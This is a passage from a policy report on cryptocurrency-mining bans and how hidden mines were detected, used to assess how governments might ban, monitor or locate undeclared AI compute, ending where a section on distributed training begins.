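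They answer that regulators should collect as little as possible. For example, a regulator might learn whether a training run had passed a threshold, but not what data the developer used. They also think AI companies might accept more monitoring than critics expect, since the largest have already made voluntary safety commitments to the government. The objections are much stronger against monitoring built into chips than against an annual electricity return, because a yearly total reveals little about a model.

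Two Supreme Court cases suggest how American law might treat such information, although neither concerned computing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Opening a confidential register to the public could therefore be costly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not first have a neutral party review the demand. The owners did not dispute their duty to keep the registers. By analogy, a law that required cloud companies to keep customer records would be easier to defend than one that let officials read those records on demand.

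## Mining bans and the relocation that followed

Registration allows mining to continue, but several governments have tried to stop it on their territory. China's attempt in 2021 was by far the largest. The country had 46% of the world's hashrate two months before the main closures.

### How China closed its mines

Chinese regulators had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2013, but mining had local support. Sichuan, a province with more hydropower than it can use in the rainy season, announced a plan in 2019 to attract businesses that would consume the surplus. Its 2020 list of model companies included several miners. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, proposed in April 2019 to put mining on its list of industries to eliminate, but left it off the final version.

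By 2021 the central government had stronger reasons to act. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's Latest Crackdown on Cryptocurrencies* (2021) cites fraud, money laundering, speculation that could threaten financial stability, and electricity use that conflicted with China's promise that its carbon emissions would peak before 2030. Bitcoin's price had risen nearly 500% in about six months, which encouraged speculators and miners.

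In late February Inner Mongolia, where miners relied mainly on coal power, proposed to shut down all cryptocurrency mining by the end of April. On 21 May a State Council committee chaired by Vice Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, in one line of a three-paragraph statement. Other provinces acted within weeks. Officials in Xinjiang gave one industrial park until 2 p.m. on 9 June to stop mining, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021), and news of a similar order in Qinghai came the same day. Yunnan and Sichuan also ordered closures.

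Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes how quickly one Sichuan mine with 80,000 machines and 80 employees shut down. The province issued its order covering 26 projects on 18 June. The manager switched everything off at 9 p.m. the next day, and by 21 June villagers were loading machines onto a truck.

China issued a detailed national rule only after most of the closures. In September the NDRC and ten other central bodies prohibited new mines, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made preventing new mines part of how Beijing judges local governments on saving energy. In their notice, the agencies described mining as contributing little to the economy and required officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In January 2022 the NDRC formally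 added mining to its list of obsolete industries, China Banking News reported. Chinese courts have since refused to enforce mining contracts.

The authorities also looked for mining inside ordinary data centres. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) ordered the city's data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

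### How far the hashrate fell and how fast it recovered

Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that world hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. Caixin, using a different data provider, reported a 48% fall from a record on 13 May to 21 June. Fortune (2021) cited analysts' estimate that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week. If China still had the 46% share it held in April, a worldwide fall of 38% would mean about four-fifths of its machines stopped. Rauchs thought nearly all of them stopped, because 38% was roughly China's share just before the crackdown.

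Bitcoin's lowest daily hashrate was 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Daily readings vary a great deal by chance, so the lowest one exaggerates the fall. Monthly averages are steadier, and dividing the American hashrate by the American share gives the world total for some months: about 149 EH/s in January 2021, 120 in June, 121 in August and 188 in January 2022.

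Bloomberg's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021) reported that by early September the hashrate was up as much as 55% from its low in early July. It reached 193.64 EH/s on 21 December, about six months after the low and close to its level before the ban. In February 2022 it set a new record of 248.11 EH/s.

Bitcoin issues new coins on a fixed schedule, which encourages this kind of recovery. If 38% of the hashrate stops, each remaining machine earns about 61% more coins once the difficulty adjusts. Anyone with cheap power and a spare machine then has a good reason to switch it on.

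Chinese miners were also used to moving. Many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each year for the rainy season and back again. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 season. After the ban, miners looked abroad. The owner of the 80,000-machine site sent teams to North America and Kazakhstan, and his company bought an oilfield in Canada that could provide fuel. BIT Mining, based in Shenzhen, had delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan by 21 June and expected to send another 2,600 within days. So many miners were selling their machines that Bitmain suspended spot sales of new ones worldwide.

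Cambridge's figures show which countries gained:

| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | – | – | 9.6% | 6.5% |

China's share of global hashrate had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so the ban sped up a shift already under way. The United States gained the most afterwards, as its hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the net growth worldwide. Some of that increase came from new machines that had never been in China. Canada's share fell after August even though its hashrate rose slightly, because other countries grew faster.

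### How the mining map worked, and why China disappeared from it

The figure of zero for China's share of hashrate in August 2021 was wrong. A miner's machines connect to a pool's server, so only the pool can see where they appear to be. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance got this information from four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry), which grouped their miners' internet addresses by country and shared only the totals. Three or four of the pools contributed in any given month, with 32–38% of the world's hashrate between them, and Cambridge assumed that all other machines had the same distribution across countries. Most of the pools were once headquartered in China, so Cambridge's map may have overstated China's share.

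The method also assumes that a miner's internet address shows where the machines are. A miner can hide their location with a virtual private network or a proxy, which routes the connection through a computer elsewhere. Miners normally avoid distant proxies, because even a short delay makes them lose more blocks to faster rivals.

In July and August 2021 the pools reported almost no hashrate from mainland China. In September they reported 30.47 EH/s, or 22.3% of the world total. Miners could hardly have built enough hidden sites in a month to produce that much hashrate. Cambridge concluded that many miners had probably kept running all summer behind foreign proxies, and later felt safe enough to switch to proxies inside China.

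Cambridge's totals support this explanation. Hashrate outside China appeared to fall from about 121 EH/s in August to 106 EH/s in September, while companies abroad were installing machines as fast as they could. The most likely reason is that at least 14 EH/s of the hashrate attributed to other countries in August was really in China. The August data put a combined 11 EH/s in Germany and Ireland, where Cambridge knew of no significant mining. China probably had about 70 EH/s before the ban (46% of roughly 150 EH/s), so about a fifth of its mining may never have stopped, which fits the estimate that four-fifths did.

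Some mining continued after the ban, even though the map showed none. But the fall in world hashrate was real, because machines that hide their location behind a proxy still count toward the world total.

### China's share since the ban

Cambridge's map ends in January 2022, when China had about 40 EH/s, more than half of its probable level before the ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China third, behind the United States and Russia, with 14.1% of global hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. The research firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

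Sales of mining machines also suggest that mining has revived in China. Canaan, which makes the machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Selling the machines in China is still legal. The figures are indirect evidence, since buyers can take machines abroad and American tariffs had disrupted Canaan's sales in the United States, but a tenfold increase in that share would be hard to explain without such a revival.

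Miners told Reuters they had returned because some provinces have more electricity than they can use or send elsewhere. One miner in Xinjiang said that "people mine where electricity is cheap." Some local governments had also built too many data centres, which left them with spare power and computing capacity.

The ban may have cut the electricity used by mining in China by less than the country's falling share of mining suggests. At Cambridge's average efficiency for 2021, 63.6 joules per terahash, China's roughly 70 EH/s would have drawn 4.5 gigawatts before cooling. At the average for the end of 2024, 23.7 joules per terahash, 145 EH/s would draw 3.4 gigawatts, about a quarter less. These estimates are rough, and hidden mines may use older machines that draw more. Without the ban, however, China might have kept a much larger share of an industry that has grown several times over.

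China has continued to enforce its ban. In December 2025 Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, said that a crackdown in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut world hashrate by about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) lowered the estimate to about 20 EH/s. Measured hashrate can fall 8% in a day by chance, so Kong's figure was weak evidence of a real decline. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put China's share of world hashrate at 12.2% in mid-2026 and said that enforcement in Xinjiang was still reducing underground mining.

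### How large the American share is

The American share is also uncertain, even though mining there is legal. In Cambridge's 2025 survey, the United States accounted for 75.4% of the mining respondents reported. But the survey covered only 48% of the world's hashrate, American firms were much more likely to take part, and Cambridge received no data from China. It warned readers to treat the percentage with caution and cited another estimate of 36%. Hashrate Index gave 37.8% in late 2025 and 36.7% in mid-2026.

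The survey sets an approximate minimum for the US share of global hashrate. If respondents had 48% of the world's hashrate and 75.4% of that was in the United States, their American machines alone made up about 36% of the world total. That would be the full US share only if almost every American miner had answered, so the true share in mid-2024 was probably higher, unless hosting companies and their customers reported some of the same machines twice.

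The figures for Russia are even further apart. Respondents reported 2.3% of their mining there, but Hashrate Index puts the country's share at 17.2%. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that runs a mining pool and sells mining hardware, so it has useful contacts in the industry but is not an independent observer.

### Restrictions in the places that received miners

Kazakhstan welcomed miners in 2021 and soon ran short of power. Its hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October. Repeated power cuts, then a week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022, forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining, pursued unregistered miners and introduced licences in 2023. According to Philpot, it has also rationed miners' electricity and made them sell coins through the country's official financial centre. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6% of the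 world total, though a recent decree offers miners tax exemptions.

New York's restriction was much narrower. For two years from November 2022, the state stopped issuing new permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply mines directly. Existing mines could keep running, and new ones could open if they bought power from the grid. The state had 9.8% of American hashrate at the end of 2021, so any company that wanted to burn gas for a new mine could build in many other places.

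Russia legalised mining nationally in late 2024 but banned it in ten regions from January 2025 until 2031, including the North Caucasus republics and occupied parts of Ukraine. It also banned winter mining in parts of Siberia that are short of power, and later banned mining year-round in southern Irkutsk.

| Place | Measure | Effect | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Closure of mines and a ban on new ones | Share fell from 46% to 21% in nine months and 12% by mid-2026 | World hashrate nearly recovered in six months |
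| Kazakhstan, from late 2021 | Rationing, taxes and licences | Hashrate fell from 27 to 15 EH/s | World hashrate grew fivefold from January 2022, almost all of it elsewhere |
| New York, 2022–24 | No new permits for fossil-fuel plants that power mines | Existing mines kept running | Probably small, and limited to mines not yet built |
| Russia, from 2025 | Year-round or winter bans in some regions | National hashrate stayed at about 160–170 EH/s | Probably to other parts of Russia |

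Policy explains only some of these changes. World hashrate fell about 12% between December 2025 and June 2026, mainly because bitcoin had lost half its value. In the last three months of that period, Kazakhstan's hashrate fell 17% while the world's fell 6%, so local conditions can explain only part of Kazakhstan's drop.

A ban can also leave out the government's own mines. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the second quarter. Philpot attributes this to the state running most of the country's mining while the police pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid.

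### Whether the Chinese ban worked

Global mining recovered within months of China's ban and then grew well beyond its old level, which suggests that a ban only moves computing elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint because miners who left China lost access to its hydropower.

The Chinese figures suggest that a determined state can quickly remove most of an industry from its territory. Officials stopped perhaps four-fifths of the world's largest mining industry in about a month, even though the machines were movable and their owners had strong reasons to hide them. Some owners had mounted machines on trucks or bribed local officials. Underground mining later recovered, but China's share in mid-2026 was still little more than a quarter of its April 2021 level.

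Both claims are largely true, and which one matters depends on the government's goal. A government gains from miners leaving if it wants to protect its own grid or financial system, but gains almost nothing if it wants to reduce the world's mining. The same distinction applies to AI. A country that bans large AI sites to save electricity would not mind if developers built them elsewhere, but one that fears dangerous models would have to, because a model trained abroad is just as dangerous and harder for its own inspectors to monitor.

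### Why a ban on AI compute would work differently

Moving an AI site costs far more than moving a mine, even apart from the technical limits. The Stargate campus in Abilene is designed for about 400,000 Nvidia chips. At 2024 prices for the previous generation, that many chips would cost at least $10 billion. If they last five years, together they lose more than $5 million in value every day, whether they are running or packed in crates. Moving them across a border could also require an export licence.

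Miners have no customers to lose when they relocate, because the network pays whoever finds a block, wherever the machine is. They may also have few staff to move, since the Sichuan mine needed only one employee for every thousand machines. An AI developer depends on researchers who may not want to emigrate and on customers who are subject to local law. A government could therefore still fine a developer or block its sales after its chips had left, whereas China had little power over miners once they had gone.

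Replacing lost AI capacity would probably also take longer than replacing lost mining capacity did. Miners in 2021 could restart old machines or install ones stored in warehouses. Demand for advanced AI chips, by contrast, has often exceeded supply, and a large data centre takes years to plan and build. Closing a major site would raise the price of renting chips elsewhere and encourage other companies to build, but AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's rule that divides the same income among the remaining miners.

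All of this makes AI compute easier to ban than mining, but few governments want to ban it. The Chinese ban shows what a state can do when it is willing to lose an industry. China's planners considered mining almost worthless, and in the same notice that closed the industry, China tried to protect cloud computing and big data. A government that closed its AI sites would give up tax revenue, investment and military advantages, and other countries would compete for the business. So far, no major government has been willing to give up its AI industry.

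### The data-centre moratoria of 2026

American states and towns have instead begun to delay new data centres. They cite electricity, water and pollution, and the measures do not aim to control AI models. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in twelve months. Of the bills for the 2026 legislative sessions, 11% offered new or larger incentives to build, compared with 32% in an earlier count.

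Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data center projects. Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) described a plan to halt projects above 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects. Legislators approved the plan, but the governor vetoed it.

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June, along with measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). Large projects requesting more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Some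 legislators want stricter rules, and Dalban (2026) reported in early December that a bill was on its way to the governor (*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that industry supporters feared other states would copy New York. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres, but by August governors and state lawmakers were still hesitant. Local governments have been much quicker. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction. In Congress, Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House energy committee, still opposes a national pause, according to *Top House Republican stands firm against data center bans* (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

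These moratoria resemble New York's earlier mining rule more than China's ban, because they let existing sites keep running. Ethiopia similarly froze new mining permits in mid-2025, and Norway began opposing new mines the same year. Ethiopia's hashrate was a third higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier, while Norway's held steady.

A pause on new sites is also the easiest kind of restriction to avoid. A developer cannot cheaply move the chips in Abilene, but it can put its next building in another state. It could also build in New York just below the 50-megawatt threshold, and that site could still be large enough for a frontier training run. The pause is therefore likely to change where companies build much more than how much AI compute they have, unless many of the states with spare power adopt similar rules at the same time.

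AI developers may also be able to get around a moratorium by converting old mines, which already have the grid connections they want. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Whether a pause on new data centres covers a converted mine will depend on how each rule defines a new site.

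## How hidden mines were found

Officials can only enforce a ban or a register against sites they know about. Governments looked for illegal mines mainly by tracking electricity use, but also through network traffic, heat, audits and informants. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, collects many of these cases to ask whether similar methods could reveal undeclared AI chips. Parshall states that an AI system wrote the appendix listing the cases, but the appendix cites its sources.

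### Unusual electricity use

Mining machines run day and night, so even a few stand out in a home's electricity use. The machines Iran has seized drew about 3.3 kilowatts each on average, nearly three times as much as a typical American household. A utility can screen its customers' meters for use that is unusually high or steady. Sacramento's utility, looking for indoor cannabis farms, flagged homes that averaged as little as 3.8 kilowatts, according to court filings that Parshall cites. The utility in Chelan County, Washington, watched for sustained spikes in use and had identified 28 unauthorised mines by March 2018.

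Meter readings are less useful if a miner steals electricity before it reaches the meter. The utility can then compare what it supplies to an area with what its customers' meters record:

unbilled electricity = electricity supplied − metered use − normal losses in the lines

China's State Grid treats the area served by one transformer as a problem if more than 7% of its electricity goes missing in a month. Suppose the normal loss is 3% and a mine steals a steady 26 kilowatts, or 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Parshall calculates that the loss would pass 7% if the area received less than about 475,000 kilowatt-hours a month. In a larger area, the same theft would keep the loss within the 7% limit.

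The best-documented campaign of this kind was against cannabis growers in British Columbia, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and used measurements at more than 9,000 points on its network to compare supply with metered use. It says theft fell by more than 80%. Much of the fall came before the network-wide comparison was ready, so the smart meters were probably the main cause.

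Comparing supply with metered use misses any mine whose operator pays for its electricity. Screening meter readings can catch some of those mines, but not one that uses little electricity compared with the other equipment on the same meter.

### Malaysia and Iran

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found 13,827 premises that had illegally used power to mine between 2020 and August 2025. The theft cost TNB RM4.6 billion ($1.11 billion), about $80,000 per site, according to The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025). By late November the totals were 14,489 premises and RM5.14 billion, though the newer sum also includes some electricity theft not linked to mining.

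Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that TNB keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants. TNB also watches for spikes in demand and signs of meter tampering, and has tried putting meters on local transformers. In February 2026 the deputy prime minister told parliament that smart meters had revealed 5,133 power thefts of all kinds since 2021, with the annual number rising from 379 to 1,900. More smart meters could explain part of that rise.

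Finding a mine in Malaysia did not usually lead to a criminal case. The authorities had opened only 77 investigation papers by November 2025, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025), or about one for every 190 premises. The country has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining.

Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025) reported that Iranian authorities had seized 240,000 machines in three years. Tavanir, the state electricity company, estimated that these had drawn 800 megawatts. Another Tavanir official estimated that about 700,000 machines were still running. If the counts of seized and running machines are both right, Iran had found only about a quarter of the total. The 700,000 estimate is uncertain, and Tavanir may have an interest in blaming miners for power shortages.

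Russia also has many more suspected mines than proven ones. In August 2025 the electricity retailer in the Irkutsk region estimated that the region had more than 8,000 illegal mining points and said the real number was significantly higher. The retailer had won 855 lawsuits in the five years to August 2023.

### Network addresses

Mining machines connect to pools over the internet, so an authority that can see network traffic can look for addresses that contact known pools. This can reveal even a single machine, but not how large a mine is or whether the computer's owner knows about the mining. The apparent location can also be wrong if the connection passes through a proxy.

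In September 2021, officials in China's Zhejiang province began investigating mining at public bodies. They screened 4,699 suspicious addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 public bodies, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021). Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* reported that inspectors then visited 20 of the bodies and confirmed mining at 119 addresses.

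Forkast later reported that inspectors had concluded that 34 public bodies chose to mine, while malware had made computers at another 32 mine without their consent. The visits mattered because network traffic alone could not have separated the two groups. The authorities stopped 68 mining machines and punished 48 people. Even at 3.3 kilowatts each, those machines would have drawn only about 220 kilowatts in total.

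Neighbouring Jiangsu found 4,502 mining addresses that used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 10.8 megawatts. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune (2021). Cambridge's figure for China that September implies that the country's hidden mining drew about 1.9 gigawatts, assuming the year's average machine efficiency, so the addresses found in Jiangsu accounted for less than 1% of it.

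Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, tested for hidden mines by cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. Demand for electricity fell by 3.2 megawatts, about what 900 mining machines use. The same test would work poorly for AI training, because chips in one building can keep exchanging results without an internet connection. AI training also has no equivalent of a public mining pool for investigators to watch.

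### Heat, noise and informants

A mine turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. TNB uses drones and handheld thermal detectors, which can help inspectors check a suspicious building but are less useful for searching a whole city, because many businesses give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a computing site drawing about 100 kilowatts has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. A typical illegal mine in Iran is close to that size.

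There is less evidence of mines being found by their noise. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, mentions heavy-duty ventilation, which neighbours might hear, at Malaysian mines in rented shops and homes, but gives no count of mines found that way.

Neighbours notice when a mine disrupts their electricity. In Makhachkala, the capital of Dagestan, residents of an apartment block complained about voltage surges, and police and engineers who investigated found 620 mining machines in the underground car park. In May 2021 one Chinese region opened a platform for the public to report mines, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). Iran enlisted spies to find mines at a time when 85% of its mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021).

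British and Spanish records of all kinds of electricity theft, not just theft by miners, give some idea of how useful informants are. In 2013, five British suppliers got nearly half their leads from meter readers and the companies that run the meters, 24% from tip-offs, police and other sources, and only 8% from data analysis. Smart meters have probably changed those shares since. In Spain, public tip-offs to the utility Endesa were only slightly more reliable than its other leads. About 20% of the inspections that followed tip-offs in 2024 found theft, compared with 17% of all its inspections.

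### Who protected the miners

Informants and auditors are most useful when the people responsible for finding a mine gain from leaving it alone. A miner quoted in Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* said many local governments had worked with miners to raise money before China's ban, and he expected miners with better connections to be allowed to stay. In November 2021 the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, over accusations that included abusing his power to support mining. Anti-corruption inspectors also took part in the Zhejiang visits.

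Electricity suppliers could gain too, because a mine is a valuable customer for a plant with power it cannot otherwise sell. China's national notice of September 2021 specifically barred small hydropower plants from supplying mines directly. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* reported that miners in Iran put machines in mosques and schools, which receive free or subsidised electricity. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* reported that the police there were often busy elsewhere.

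### The Wyoming mine and its owners

Some sites are easy to see but have owners the government does not know about. One was the Wyoming mine near Francis E. Warren Air Force Base that President Biden ordered MineOne to sell. MineOne, which was ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought the land in June 2022 and then built the mine. It did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

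The committee learned of the purchase from a tip. Microsoft had a data centre next door that supported the Pentagon, and Microsoft's security team sent the committee a report in August 2022, according to The Japan Times (2023). The team warned that the mining site could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". MineOne filed the transaction only after the committee's staff had investigated.

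The president's order of 13 May 2024 also required MineOne to remove the mining equipment. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2024), the company had 120 days to sell to an approved buyer under government supervision. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) said that the equipment could help with surveillance and espionage, but it did not accuse MineOne of spying.

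The order came 21 months after Microsoft's report. Neither satellite images nor electricity records would have identified the owners, though a register that required companies to name their ultimate owners might have. The owners of AI data centres can also be hard to identify.

### How large a hidden AI site would be

An H100 server with eight chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. Parshall assumes that it runs at about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, and that cooling adds 60%. The total is therefore about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, which gives these comparisons:

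| Site | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kilowatts |
| Average illegal mine found in Iran by 2021, with 40 machines | 130 kilowatts |
| 10,000 H100s | 16 megawatts |
| Iran's largest seizure by June 2021, with 7,000 machines | 23 megawatts |
| A gigawatt AI campus | 1,000 megawatts |

The average for Iran is based on the 5,380 illegal mines and 216,758 pieces of hardware that Forkast reported. The report of the largest seizure comes from The Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date* (2021). Both power figures assume 3.3 kilowatts per machine, so they would be lower if the machines were older models.

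The smallest AI site in the table matters because MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 120 times as much power as the average Iranian mine. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 months, under the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4. A gigawatt campus would draw about 7,500 times as much power as the average mine, so its owner could hardly hide it the same way.

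### Looking for covert data centres

Satellite images are most useful for larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. They conclude that analysts can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

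Koopmanschap and Barten base their rough upper limit for a single hidden site on sales records. Analysts had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips need not be together or hidden, so the figure is weak evidence of how many covert sites exist.

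Large computing sites use power steadily, so inspectors can also search for them in electricity records. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. But smelters and chemical plants also run continuously, so an inspector who found an unexplained load of 16 megawatts would still have to determine what was using it.

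Parshall estimates how many places inspectors would have to visit. A hidden site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power for that to be less than a fifth of their total. Several hundred sites could host 2,048 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding one such site within two years, inspectors would need to make 329 visits a year if they always recognised the chips. If they recognised them only half the time, they would need 1,525 visits a year because they would have to return to the same places. Either number seems feasible, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

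The 95% is a target Parshall chose, not a measured success rate. The calculation also assumes that inspectors have unfalsified grid data and know roughly how large the hidden site is. A government looking for illegal sites on its own territory might have such data. Checking a rival government would be much harder, because the rival could control both the utility and the covert site.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and searches of suspicious sites only as supplements to their six main approaches. To find undeclared chips, they would rely more on tracking chips from the factory and on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, though they say it is unclear how effective the last three are.

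Large AI projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. A covert project could involve fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that AI automation could reduce the number needed.

Other studies also find limits to remote monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes satellites and similar methods as a valuable starting point, but limited against a concerted attempt at concealment. On-site inspections provide stronger evidence, but the inspected country has to agree to them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet.

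*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that governments could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its proposal relies on installing special hardware in data centres, so it is more useful for sites inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals also focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

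### Whether large sites get found

Mining seizures are a biased sample because they leave out the mines that remain hidden, which nobody can count. Estimates of total activity suggest how many the authorities miss. Iran may have found a quarter of its illegal machines. Parshall estimates that BC Hydro, before it had smart meters, caught perhaps a tenth of the cannabis growers who stole electricity each year.

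These figures do not show whether large sites are easier to find than small ones. China's 1.9 gigawatts of hidden mining could have come from about 80 mines as large as the biggest one Iran seized, or from more than 14,000 mines of Iran's average size. No public data show which is closer. Many of the largest mines that China closed were not hidden. State Grid, for example, had already identified the 26 projects that Sichuan ordered to shut down.

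Almost all the cases Parshall collected involved stolen electricity or a home account used for a business, so the utility had a financial reason to investigate. An AI developer that paid its bills would be a good customer. Parshall concludes that utilities would find such a developer's site only if a regulator asked them to look.

The mining record therefore gives some confidence that a government can find large AI sites on its own territory, if it wants to and its officials do not protect them. A 16-megawatt site needs a substantial power supply, and the engineers who build and run that supply will know it exists. The record gives much less confidence that other countries could find a site a government is hiding from them, because the utilities, police and auditors who found illegal mines would then be working for the government hiding the site.

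## Whether AI training could disperse as mining did

A hidden AI project needs a large site only if its chips have to be in one place. Mining could disperse because each machine makes its guesses independently, so unplugging one loses only a few guesses. Chips in a training run depend on one another, which has so far kept the largest runs in large buildings, but engineers have begun to reduce that dependence.

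### Why training chips have to stay connected

In the standard training method, many copies of a model each process part of a batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient, which lists how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change before starting the next batch. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

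Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a simple formula for the time one exchange takes:

time = 2 × number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed

The 2 is there because each copy sends its own gradient and receives the average. For a model with 72 billion weights, at 32 bits each, an exchange moves about 4.6 trillion bits. The table shows how long that takes, and how long a run with 100,000 exchanges would spend on communication alone. Most of the link speeds come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

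| Link | Speed | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the network ports of one Nvidia rack (72 chips) | 28.8 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| One data-centre port | 400 gigabits per second | 12 seconds | 13 days |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 7.7 minutes | 1.5 years |
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 21 hours | 240 years |

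Frontier models are also too large for one chip, so developers split each copy across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) gives typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second.

A training step cannot end until every chip has finished its share of the computation, so one failure stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Data centre staff can swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy of the model. If the chips belonged to volunteers who left every few minutes, the run would hardly progress.

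### Exchanging results less often

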